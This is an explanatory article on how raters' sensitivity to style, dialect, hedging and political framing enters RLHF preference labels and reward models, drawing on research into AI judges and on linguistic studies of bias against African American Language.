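# How style, dialect and political framing sway ratings of AI text, and what reward models learn from it

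## How ratings of text become training rewards

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on ratings of text. A rater compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a training procedure then adjusts the chatbot to write more answers like the ones raters pick. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is still in use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of that model's training.

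Besides an answer's substance, its length, formality, dialect, expressed confidence and political slant can all affect its rating, and whatever affects ratings consistently can end up in the trained model. Some of this is deliberate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and of subtle tastes that are hard to quantify. This becomes a problem when a stylistic habit is rewarded in place of quality.

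Four terms for features of language recur in this subject. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal, casual or technical. For example, "Kindly refrain from smoking on the premises" is a formal way to ask people not to smoke. Dialect is the variety of a language that a regional or social group uses, with its own regular grammar and sounds. In African American Language (AAL), which many Black Americans speak, "She be working Saturdays" means that she usually works on Saturdays. Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and institutions treat as the norm, has no habitual "be" and uses the simple present, as in "She works Saturdays." A hedge is a phrase that expresses uncertainty, as in "I think the museum closes at five, but it may be six." Ideological framing is wording that presents an issue as one political side sees it, as in "Congress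 should repeal the death tax," where the other side would say "estate tax."

### One pair and its label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the health benefits of regular exercise. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible answers. One is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The other makes a similar point in technical language, beginning "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A rater sees the question and both answers, then chooses between them, often on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early interface at the AI company Anthropic had eight points, so raters could not choose a tie.

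Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert describes this as common practice. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The "chosen" label means only that the rater found that response better than the other one, so both may be correct or both may be wrong.

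The label also doesn't record the rater's reason. A rater who picks the technical answer about exercise may have judged it more precise or taken its long words as a sign of expertise, and the label is the same either way. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that even the raters may not know why they preferred one response.

Researchers therefore infer raters' reasons from patterns across many pairs. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons of AI answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. They used a statistical model to estimate the separate contributions of citations, length and content. An answer with more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win for each standard deviation of difference. An answer that cited a wider spread of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Raters didn't have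 to state these preferences or even be aware of them. The estimates are associations, though, and an unmeasured feature correlated with citations could account for part of them.

Links like these are "naturally occurring" because they arise when ordinary raters judge ordinary text. An attacker or experimenter can also plant a link, for instance by inserting a code word into some responses and marking all of those as winners. Bharadwaj and colleagues found natural links in a 2,500-example sample of the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one response contained jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list or similar structure, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Neither figure proves a bias, since a list, for example, can make an answer easier to use.

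### From labels to a score

Raters cannot score the millions of responses that a model produces during training, so developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, typically at the last token (the final word or word fragment), into one number.

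The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is *e* raised to a score *r*, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because the difference stays the same.

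Training needs a measure of error, the loss, and for one pair this is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected).

When the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss, and the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly have the most influence on these adjustments.

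Minimising this loss determines how far apart two responses score, as well as which one scores higher. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in formality, and the formal response wins 55 of them. If the reward model adds no points for formality, its average loss is 0.693. If it adds 1 point, the loss rises to 0.763, because its predictions are overconfident in the 45 pairs where the informal response won. The loss is lowest, at 0.688, when the model adds 0.20 points, which gives the formal response a predicted win probability of exactly 55%. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph that covers RLHF in passing, explains that fitting the loss moves the model's predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the human labels. The reward model therefore learns raters' biases as closely as it learns their judgements of accuracy.

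Real pairs of answers differ in many ways at once, so a reward model can learn to reward the wrong difference. If accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, the model can fit the same labels by rewarding accuracy, length or both. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress that many reward functions fit the same preference data and that a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity. Even in the ideal case, comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant that can vary from prompt to prompt.

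### From a score to a new model

The policy is the language model that developers train to produce responses with high scores. In each round it writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this can drive the policy towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point, and the quantity that they maximise is

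average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples responses from the current policy, subtracts each response's log probability under the starting model from its log probability under the policy, and averages the differences. The penalty is largest when the policy often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. Increasing the coefficient β strengthens the penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model and gives it less freedom to pursue reward.

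This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis. In the ideal policy, the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 1 point higher, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1, so even a slight bias in the labels can become a strong tendency in the policy. Training in practice stops short of the ideal policy but moves toward it. The size of the scores matters as well as their order, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair alike can therefore produce different policies.

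A simpler way to use a reward model, best-of-N selection, requires no further training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them changes nothing, but raising N selects more strongly for what the reward model favors. Researchers often use best-of-N as a baseline for RLHF because it leaves the underlying model unchanged. A related method, rejection sampling, then trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring responses, commonly chosen from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

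### AI judges

The rater can also be an AI judge, a language model prompted to rate responses or choose between them. A typical prompt contains the user's question, two responses, a list of criteria such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and an instruction to choose A, B or a tie.

Developers use AI judges to label training data and to evaluate finished models. In labelling, the judge's verdicts replace or supplement human labels in the preference pairs. Cost is a strong motive for this, and Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI label at less than a cent. In evaluation, the judge compares the models' answers, and researchers report how often each model wins. Bias in labelling passes into the reward and from there into the policy, while bias in evaluation distorts the win rates. If judges with the same bias did both jobs, the evaluation would count the habit the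 policy learned from that bias as an improvement.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a bias shared by all of them does not. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), however, treats human labels as a noisy target rather than as the truth, because they carry the biases of the people who wrote them. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with human raters would share any bias common to those raters.

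Telling an AI judge to ignore a feature may do little. Hou and colleagues ran four AI judges on the scientific answers and found that two of them, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer responses. Adding a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias left at least 97% of each judge's decisions unchanged. Other parts of the prompt can have a large effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers after seeing worked examples. With the answers held fixed, examples that leaned towards acceptance inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark, but examples that leaned equally far towards rejection did not lower it by a similar amount. The experiment did not cover judges that choose between two responses.

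### Measures of effect and how to convert them

Studies of these effects come from several disciplines and report them in different units. The simplest unit is the win rate, the share of comparisons won by responses with a given feature. Researchers often compute it on matched pairs, two versions of a text that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The skew rate is the win rate of the version in which researchers strengthened that feature.

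A logistic coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of winning for each one-unit increase in a feature. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 55% win rate means odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22, and the natural logarithm of 1.22 is 0.20. This equals the score gap above because the Bradley–Terry formula is itself a logistic model. The unit needs checking each time, because a coefficient per standard deviation of length and one per extra word can differ a hundredfold even when they describe the same effect.

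The correlation *r* runs from −1 to +1. If exactly one response in each pair has the feature and the order of the responses is random, *r* is twice the win rate minus 1, so a 55% win rate gives 0.10. Across five style features, Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average *r* of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences. Under those conditions, these values would correspond to win rates of 44% and 68%. Some of the features vary by degree, so the conversion gives only a rough sense of scale.

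Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means, divided by a standard deviation. For matched pairs, it is the average difference between the two versions' scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a paired *d* of 0.5 means that the version with the higher average scores higher in about 69% of pairs. The table compares the measures under these simplifying assumptions.

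| Win rate | Odds | Score gap or logistic coefficient | Correlation *r* | Paired *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 54.4% (jargon in the Skywork sample) | 1.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 65.5% (structure in the same sample) | 1.90 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 69.1% | 2.24 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A paired *d* is not comparable with a *d* between independent groups, such as two sets of listeners who each hear a different speaker. The independent *d* divides the gap between the means by the spread of the scores, while the paired *d* divides it by the spread of the differences. Two versions of one text share most of their content, so their scores rise and fall together and the differences vary little. If the paired scores correlate at 0.9, a gap of half a standard deviation between the means gives an independent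 *d* of 0.5 and a paired *d* of 1.12. With an independent *d* of 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 64% of the time. With a paired *d* of 0.5, the version with the higher mean scores higher in 69% of pairs.

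## When a cue is a bias and when it is evidence of quality

Several things could explain why raters in the Skywork sample tended to choose answers with lists or similar structure. Lists may make answers better by making the steps easier to follow. They may be correlated with something else that makes answers better, for example if the models that write lists also make fewer mistakes. Raters may like lists for their own sake, or they may take a list as a sign of careful work when the answer is careless.

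A developer would want to treat these cases differently. If lists make answers clearer, the reward model should favour them. If lists only accompany accuracy, rewarding them will produce more lists without improving accuracy. If raters mistake lists for care, the reward model will learn the same mistake. If raters simply like lists, the case is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the developer counts pleasing the reader as part of quality.

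Citations can mislead one group of raters and help another judge quality. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on chatbots that search the web, checked whether each cited source supported the claim beside it. Answers with more supporting citations won more often (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same association with winning (0.27). Voters may have taken the presence of a citation for good sourcing. On *SciArena* (2025), the platform behind the comparisons that Hou and colleagues analysed, researchers judging scientific answers preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed.

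### Spurious and partly informative cues

Lamparth and colleagues give a formal definition of a spurious feature. They assume that each response has a true reward *R*, its actual quality, and that researchers have listed some measurable features, such as length, confidence and flattery. Feature *i* is spurious if

E[*R* | prompt, all listed features] = E[*R* | prompt, all listed features except *i*],

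where E stands for the expected value. In words, once someone knows the prompt and the other features, learning feature *i* does not change their estimate of quality. Suppose that two answers to the same question are equally accurate, complete and clear, but one has more exclamation marks. If such answers are equally good on average, exclamation marks are a spurious cue.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which other features are on the list. If the list omits completeness, length will act as a proxy for it and will not count as spurious, because longer answers tend to be more complete. Adding completeness to the list may make length spurious. The collection of texts matters too, since length is a weaker sign of completeness when a model pads its answers. The definition also requires texts in which one feature varies while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues point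 out that a very short response has little room for exclamation marks, so their number cannot vary freely at a given length. If a feature could not vary at all, the equation would hold automatically, and the feature would count as spurious for no good reason.

Many cues reflect quality only some of the time. Length is the standard example. Longer answers can be more comprehensive, but flattery, hedging and padding also make answers longer. Because length partly reflects quality, the definition does not class it as spurious, and so cannot separate the justified part of raters' preference for long answers from the unjustified part.

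### Why preference labels cannot identify a spurious cue

The definition refers to true reward, which preference labels do not record. Suppose again that formal answers win 55% of pairs that differ only in formality, so raters act as if formality were worth 0.20 points. Its true value could be 0.20 points, but it could also be zero, in which case raters overrate it by 0.20, or 0.50, in which case they underrate it by 0.30. The labels would look the same in all three cases. We need evidence from outside the labels to distinguish them, such as a fact check or a test of whether users can do their task with the answer.

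Finding out which cues raters respond to requires assumptions, even before asking whether they are right to respond to them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out these assumptions, one of which is that no hidden factor influences both the texts raters see and the texts they prefer. Doctors using a medical chatbot, for example, may ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. Users in general would then appear to prefer jargon, although most might dislike it.

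Another assumption is that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. Complete answers are rarely short, so few pairs show whether raters want completeness or length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used simulated labels to measure how such gaps affect reward models' accuracy. They defined quality as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. In UltraFeedback, the full dataset they drew on, the correlation is 0.63. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs that resembled that data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where truthfulness and instruction-following pulled in opposite directions, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, and an ordinary test would have missed most of that drop.

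### Five hard cases

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They split the quality a rater perceives into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the rater would accept the answer, which depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with a measure of entropy. Repeating a sentence makes an answer longer without increasing its information mass.

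Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with its ordinary answers on 805 prompts. An answer pasted three times in a row won less than half the time, even though it was three times as long. Answers written to be detailed won 65.8% of comparisons, and answers written to be concise won 16.0%. Human raters gave similar results, at 61.6% and 10.8% respectively.

The tripled answer shows that length alone is not enough to win. But it is a weak test of padding, because repetition is a more obvious flaw than good padding. More information isn't always better either. Asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while humans preferred one about a third as long. When Hu and colleagues compared the concise answers with reference answers of similar length, the concise answers' win rate among humans rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. Shorter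 references usually contain less information too, so this comparison does not show whether raters had been rewarding length or information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best length also depends on the task, since a good summary is more concise than a good story.

A hedge changes what an answer claims. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 60%, "it may rain" is more accurate than "it will rain." On a settled question, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, the same hedge wrongly suggests doubt. In data that mix both kinds of question, these effects could cancel out, so hedging would have no average effect even though it mattered to every answer. Lamparth and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by holding the prompt fixed, but a reward model doesn't avoid it if it learns a single bonus or penalty for hedging across all prompts.

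Matching the user's tone can be part of a reply's quality. A formal reply to "hey whats a good cheap laptop" may seem stilted, and a breezy reply to a legal question may seem careless. Preference data contain few such mismatches. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that questions about work tend to get formal answers, so few pairs show how users would judge an informal one.

A reply can use the user's own dialect without changing the facts. "She be working Saturdays" gives the same information as its SAE equivalent. A rater who marks down the AAL sentence as an error is mistaking dialect for quality. Researchers test for this reaction with matched-guise experiments, in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. Dialect may still affect the reply's value to the user, since one AAL speaker might welcome a reply in AAL and another might find it presumptuous coming from a machine.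 A reward model that gives one score for everybody will mostly reflect the majority of raters, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that it can serve smaller groups badly.

Political claims can also be factual. "Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming" is true, and in the United States it is also associated with one party. Raters who mark it down as partisan penalise accuracy, and those who mark it up out of party loyalty are right for a bad reason. Researchers cannot build a fair matched pair by reversing the slant, because the reversed claim is false. Raters also differ in how much they value neutrality. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis of two human preference datasets in which the rule "prefer neutrality over information" agreed with 58.0% of the relevant labels in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena.

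### Regressions, matched pairs and rewrites

Researchers mainly use three designs to find out what raters respond to. One is a regression on naturally occurring pairs of answers, which estimates each feature's contribution with the other measured features held fixed. It uses real texts and can separate features that a simple count would merge. Hou and colleagues, for example, separated the number of citations from their spread. Their raters also favoured content that the rival answer lacked, by 4.2 percentage points per standard deviation, while length had no clear effect.

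A regression can adjust only for what researchers have measured, and its estimates can change with the sample. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more words and more citations. The effect of citations was no longer significant when the analysis covered only conversations in which both answers cited news, though the smaller sample could partly explain this. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) shows that the estimated effect of one feature can also depend heavily on how researchers summarise the rest of the text.

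*Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes a feature's isolated effect from its natural effect, which includes the effects of other features that usually accompany it. For example, optimistic writing usually expresses positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes part of the effect of that emotion. The natural effect helps predict how readers will respond to ordinary texts, but deciding whether a cue is spurious requires the isolated effect.

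Researchers use matched pairs to isolate the effect of one feature. If they change only the dialect of an answer and its rating falls, dialect caused the fall. But careful pairs take time to write, so there tend to be few of them, and some may contain text that nobody would normally write. Changing a hedge or a political claim can also change whether the answer is true.

Language models can rewrite thousands of answers cheaply, but they often change more than researchers ask. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of AI judges, used GPT-4 to rewrite answers with added formatting or references, and notes that this can also rephrase or expand them. A judge that prefers the new version may be responding to the extra content.

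### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a way round this problem in *RATE*. They wanted to measure how much a reward model responds to an attribute such as length or sentiment. The naive method subtracts the average score of answers without the attribute from the average score of answers with it, which mixes the attribute's effect with that of everything that accompanies it. A better method asks a language model to remove the attribute from an answer *y*, and compares the scores before and after:

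single-rewrite effect = R(*y*) − R(*y* without the attribute).

Here R is the reward model's score. The trouble is that only one of the two texts has been through the rewriter, so any other changes that the rewriter made count towards the effect. RATE therefore asks the language model to put the attribute back, and compares the two rewritten texts:

double-rewrite effect = R(*y* with the attribute removed and restored) − R(*y* without the attribute).

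Reber and colleagues illustrate this by testing whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then restored the opening "It" but left the typos fixed, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.

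The errors cancel as long as the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same pattern whether it adds or removes the attribute, and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. The second condition would fail if formality raised the score of a clean text more than that of a text full of typos, and RATE would then report the effect for clean texts only.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while RATE's estimates stayed close to zero. On several leading reward models, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the naive method's, so part of what looks like length bias may come from other features of long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rewrite each answer twice.

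RATE has limits as a test for bias. Nobody has an objective measure of how good the rewrites are, so researchers have to read and judge them. Asking for a longer rewrite will often add information, and then the estimate still combines the effects of length and content. RATE also measures only what a reward model rewards, so we need other evidence to tell whether an answer deserved the extra points.

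### Whether raters have a preference to distort

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no preference for a cue to distort. Decades of research on surveys and decision-making show that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If the same happens when people rate AI answers, some labels don't reflect any preference, and others depend on how the task was worded.

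Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets. In PRISM, they examined 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases. One person scored a "Hello" and its routine reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

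The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues found only three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

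In their best-known result, from the same dataset, they report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. To measure consistency, they compared how much each rater's scores varied among requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied among random groups of requests. They split the raters at the median of this ratio, repeatedly drew five raters at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, which random noise around a shared opinion would not produce.

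The 18.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the counts in the paper's appendix. Using only the consistent raters changed the labels of 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent raters changed 11. The two counts add up to 18.7%, so the effect of the filter alone may be closer to 11%.

The changes may also have other explanations. The measure of inconsistency compares scores for different requests, but a rater who sees real differences in harm among requests about privacy should score them differently. Li and colleagues chose borderline cases, where a small change in who rates them can easily change the majority. They interpret disagreement in their data as reflecting people's values and experience. Raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, but tailoring safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their judgements.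 If that interpretation is right, the filter may have removed people with more permissive views rather than people with no views. The raters also scored requests, while most reward models learn from comparisons of answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only such a probability. Averaging labels does not help when the wording of a question or the order of the answers determines the choice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that combining labels recovers the target only if they are all noisy samples of the same stable preference. This is difficult to check because many datasets do not reliably identify raters. Ghafouri and colleagues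 leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce better reward models.

A cue can be a bias in ratings of factual answers even if raters have no settled preference. If people choose a false answer because it has a neat list, the list has misled them, even if they would have chosen differently on another day. When preferences are unsettled on a question of taste, it is harder to call a cue a bias. If someone prefers a formal reply in the morning and a casual one in the evening, neither choice is a distortion of the other, and the developer has to decide which judgements the reward should follow.

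## How listeners and readers judge non-standard dialects

A rater who marks down "She be working Saturdays" may be reacting to the dialect itself or to what it suggests about the speaker. Psychologists and linguists were measuring such reactions decades before chatbots existed. Most of their experiments use recorded voices, but some use student essays or social media posts, which are closer to what raters of AI text see.

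### Status and solidarity

In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched-guise technique. A speaker fluent in two languages or dialects records the same passage in each, which produces a spoken matched pair. Listeners hear both recordings without knowing that one person made them, and rate each "speaker" on traits such as intelligence and friendliness.

Dragojevic, Fasoli and colleagues, in *Toward a Century of Language Attitudes Research*, describe two main dimensions on which listeners rate speakers, status (traits such as competence) and solidarity (traits such as warmth). In many countries, listeners give speakers of less prestigious varieties lower status ratings. Solidarity ratings vary more. Listeners sometimes rate these speakers as warmer, especially if the listeners speak the same variety, but they often rate speakers with foreign accents lower on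 both dimensions.

Listeners may rate an accent higher on status without liking its speakers more. In *Accent and Social Class Effects on Status and Solidarity Evaluations*, 60 American undergraduates rated speakers of standard British English higher on status than speakers of standard American English, but lower on solidarity. In *Oh, I like Your Accent*, Acheme and Cionea (2022) played 670 US students a passage in a standard American, Indian or Nigerian accent. The American accent scored highest on status, but the Indian accent scored higher than the American one on solidarity. The Nigerian and American accents did not differ significantly on solidarity.

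Acheme and Cionea used different speakers for each accent because they think the mimicked accents in many matched-guise recordings are artificial. But only one man and one woman recorded each accent, so an appealing voice could have raised an accent's score.

Listeners who speak a low-prestige variety often give it low status ratings too. Dragojevic and colleagues report that listeners from different backgrounds tend to prefer the same prestigious variety, though to different degrees. In hiring, non-standard speakers fared no better when their interviewers also spoke a non-standard variety, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*. Recruiting raters who speak AAL might therefore leave some of the bias in place.

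One explanation for these ratings is stereotyping, in which listeners infer a speaker's social group from the accent and then attribute the group's supposed traits to the speaker. Another explanation is processing fluency, or how easily a listener can follow someone's speech. In *Hear, hear! A review of accent discrimination at work*, Hideg, Shen and Koval (2024) describe an experiment in which listeners found factual statements less credible when non-native speakers made them. Listeners partly corrected for this effect once they knew about it.

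*Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, a meta-analysis of hiring studies by Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), gives mixed support to the fluency explanation. According to Hideg and colleagues, the bias in these studies was stronger for jobs that involve more communication, as the explanation predicts. But heavier accents did not bring a larger penalty, although they should be harder to follow.

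Most of this research concerns non-native accents, which generally provoke stronger reactions than regional ones. It may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the penalty for AAL, a native dialect with its own history of stigma. Some direct evidence comes from US mock-trial research, cited in *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases*, in which AAL speakers received worse ratings and more guilty verdicts than speakers of a standard variety.

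### Calls about apartments

Listeners also act on the dialect they hear. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) tested landlords in the San Francisco area. John Baugh, who could speak AAL, Chicano English and SAE, phoned each landlord once in each variety, in varying order and at least 30 minutes apart. He used a different name and return number for each variety, and always began, "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper." The table shows how often he got an appointment to view the apartment.

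| Area | White share of population | AAL | Chicano English | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

In Woodside, the SAE caller was more than twice as likely as the AAL caller to get an appointment. In East Palo Alto, where Black residents outnumbered white residents, the AAL caller did better. Weighted by the number of calls in each area, the success rates were about 67% for SAE, 60% for AAL and 47% for Chicano English. The modest overall gap between SAE and AAL therefore combines a large penalty for AAL in the whitest areas with an advantage elsewhere. An average across all raters of AI text could obscure similar differences.

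The opening sentence of Baugh's calls contains no AAL grammar, but pronunciation alone can reveal a dialect. When 421 Stanford students heard recordings of a nearly identical sentence, they identified even the least recognisable of his three guises just over 80% of the time. Landlords may have been reacting to the race they inferred from his voice. Baugh also knew the purpose of the calls, so he could have unintentionally varied his manner between guises.

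### Essays with AAL features

Readers can recognise a dialect in written text from its grammar. Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, tested how this affects grades on an exam that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass to continue their studies. They chose three old essays that had received a fail, a pass and a high pass, and corrected the surface errors in each. They then made three versions of each essay by inserting eight departures from standard written English.

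One version contained features meant to be typical of AAL, such as "hisself" for "himself". Another contained mistakes typical of people who speak English as a second language (ESL), such as missing articles and wrong word order. The third contained slips typical of SAE writers, such as misspellings and comma splices. The exam's administrator put all nine texts into the normal online grading, so the raters did not know they were part of a study. After dealing with repeat ratings by the same person, Johnson and VanBrackle had 358 ratings, or about 40 per text.

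In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the AAL version of an essay had higher odds of failing than the other version.

| Original grade of the essay | AAL version against ESL version | AAL version against SAE version |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Pass | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| High pass | 4.2 | 9.1 |

The 2.1 follows from other ratios in the paper, and Johnson and VanBrackle do not list it among their significant results. The other five ratios are significant. Johnson and VanBrackle describe an essay with a ratio of 4.2 as 4.2 times as likely to fail, but 4.2 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 20% of raters failed the SAE version of an essay, an odds ratio of 6.1 would mean that about 60% failed the AAL version, three times as many.

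Even so, the penalty is large. Compared with the best essay in SAE, the same essay in AAL had 9.1 times the odds of failing, and the worst essay in SAE had 7.5 times the odds. Eight AAL features therefore raised the odds of failing about as much as the difference in argument and organisation between the best and worst essays. This comparison is rough because each text had only about 40 ratings.

The AAL versions may have scored lower than the SAE versions partly because the features inserted into them were more conspicuous. In the middle essay, the SAE slips included two unnecessary commas and a sentence ending with a preposition, which many readers would overlook. The ESL versions are a better comparison, since missing words and wrong word order are also conspicuous, and the AAL versions still did much worse. Some of the inserted features were poor examples of AAL, such as "Study's have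 shown", which contains an apostrophe mistake that writers of any dialect might make. In the weakest essay, the AAL and SAE versions both used "was" where formal English requires "were", which may help explain the smaller gap between them.

Johnson and VanBrackle also conclude that raters were lenient towards ESL mistakes, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their ratios imply that the ESL version's odds of failing, compared with the SAE version's, were about half as high for the weakest essay, slightly lower for the middle one, and about twice as high for the best one.

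The exam tested formal written English, so raters had some justification for marking down AAL, but the grading instructions gave them no reason to penalise AAL features more than ESL mistakes. Johnson and VanBrackle, who had heard many raters discuss essays, recall that raters called dialect features "lazy" or "careless" but tended to excuse ESL writers because they were still learning. They also cite an earlier experiment in which teachers graded more leniently when they believed the writer was Asian. In both cases, readers' beliefs about the writer seem to have affected their judgment of the writing.

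### Tweets labelled offensive

Beliefs about writers can also affect the labels that developers use to train AI. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that features of African American Language (AAL) correlated with toxicity labels. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if it was written in AAL.

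Sap's team also told some annotators the likely dialect of the tweets they were labelling, and these annotators were significantly less likely to label an AAL tweet offensive. The tweets were the same, so the original labels partly reflected what annotators assumed about the writer or the dialect. This does not show which labels were right, because some annotators might have excused an offensive tweet once they knew its dialect.

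The pattern appears in other datasets too. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained models on five sets of labelled tweets, and the models tended to classify AAL tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates than SAE tweets. The tweets were naturally occurring, not matched pairs, so differences in content could explain some of the gap. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, argue that models tend to amplify the bias in their training labels and so wrongly flag many harmless AAL texts.

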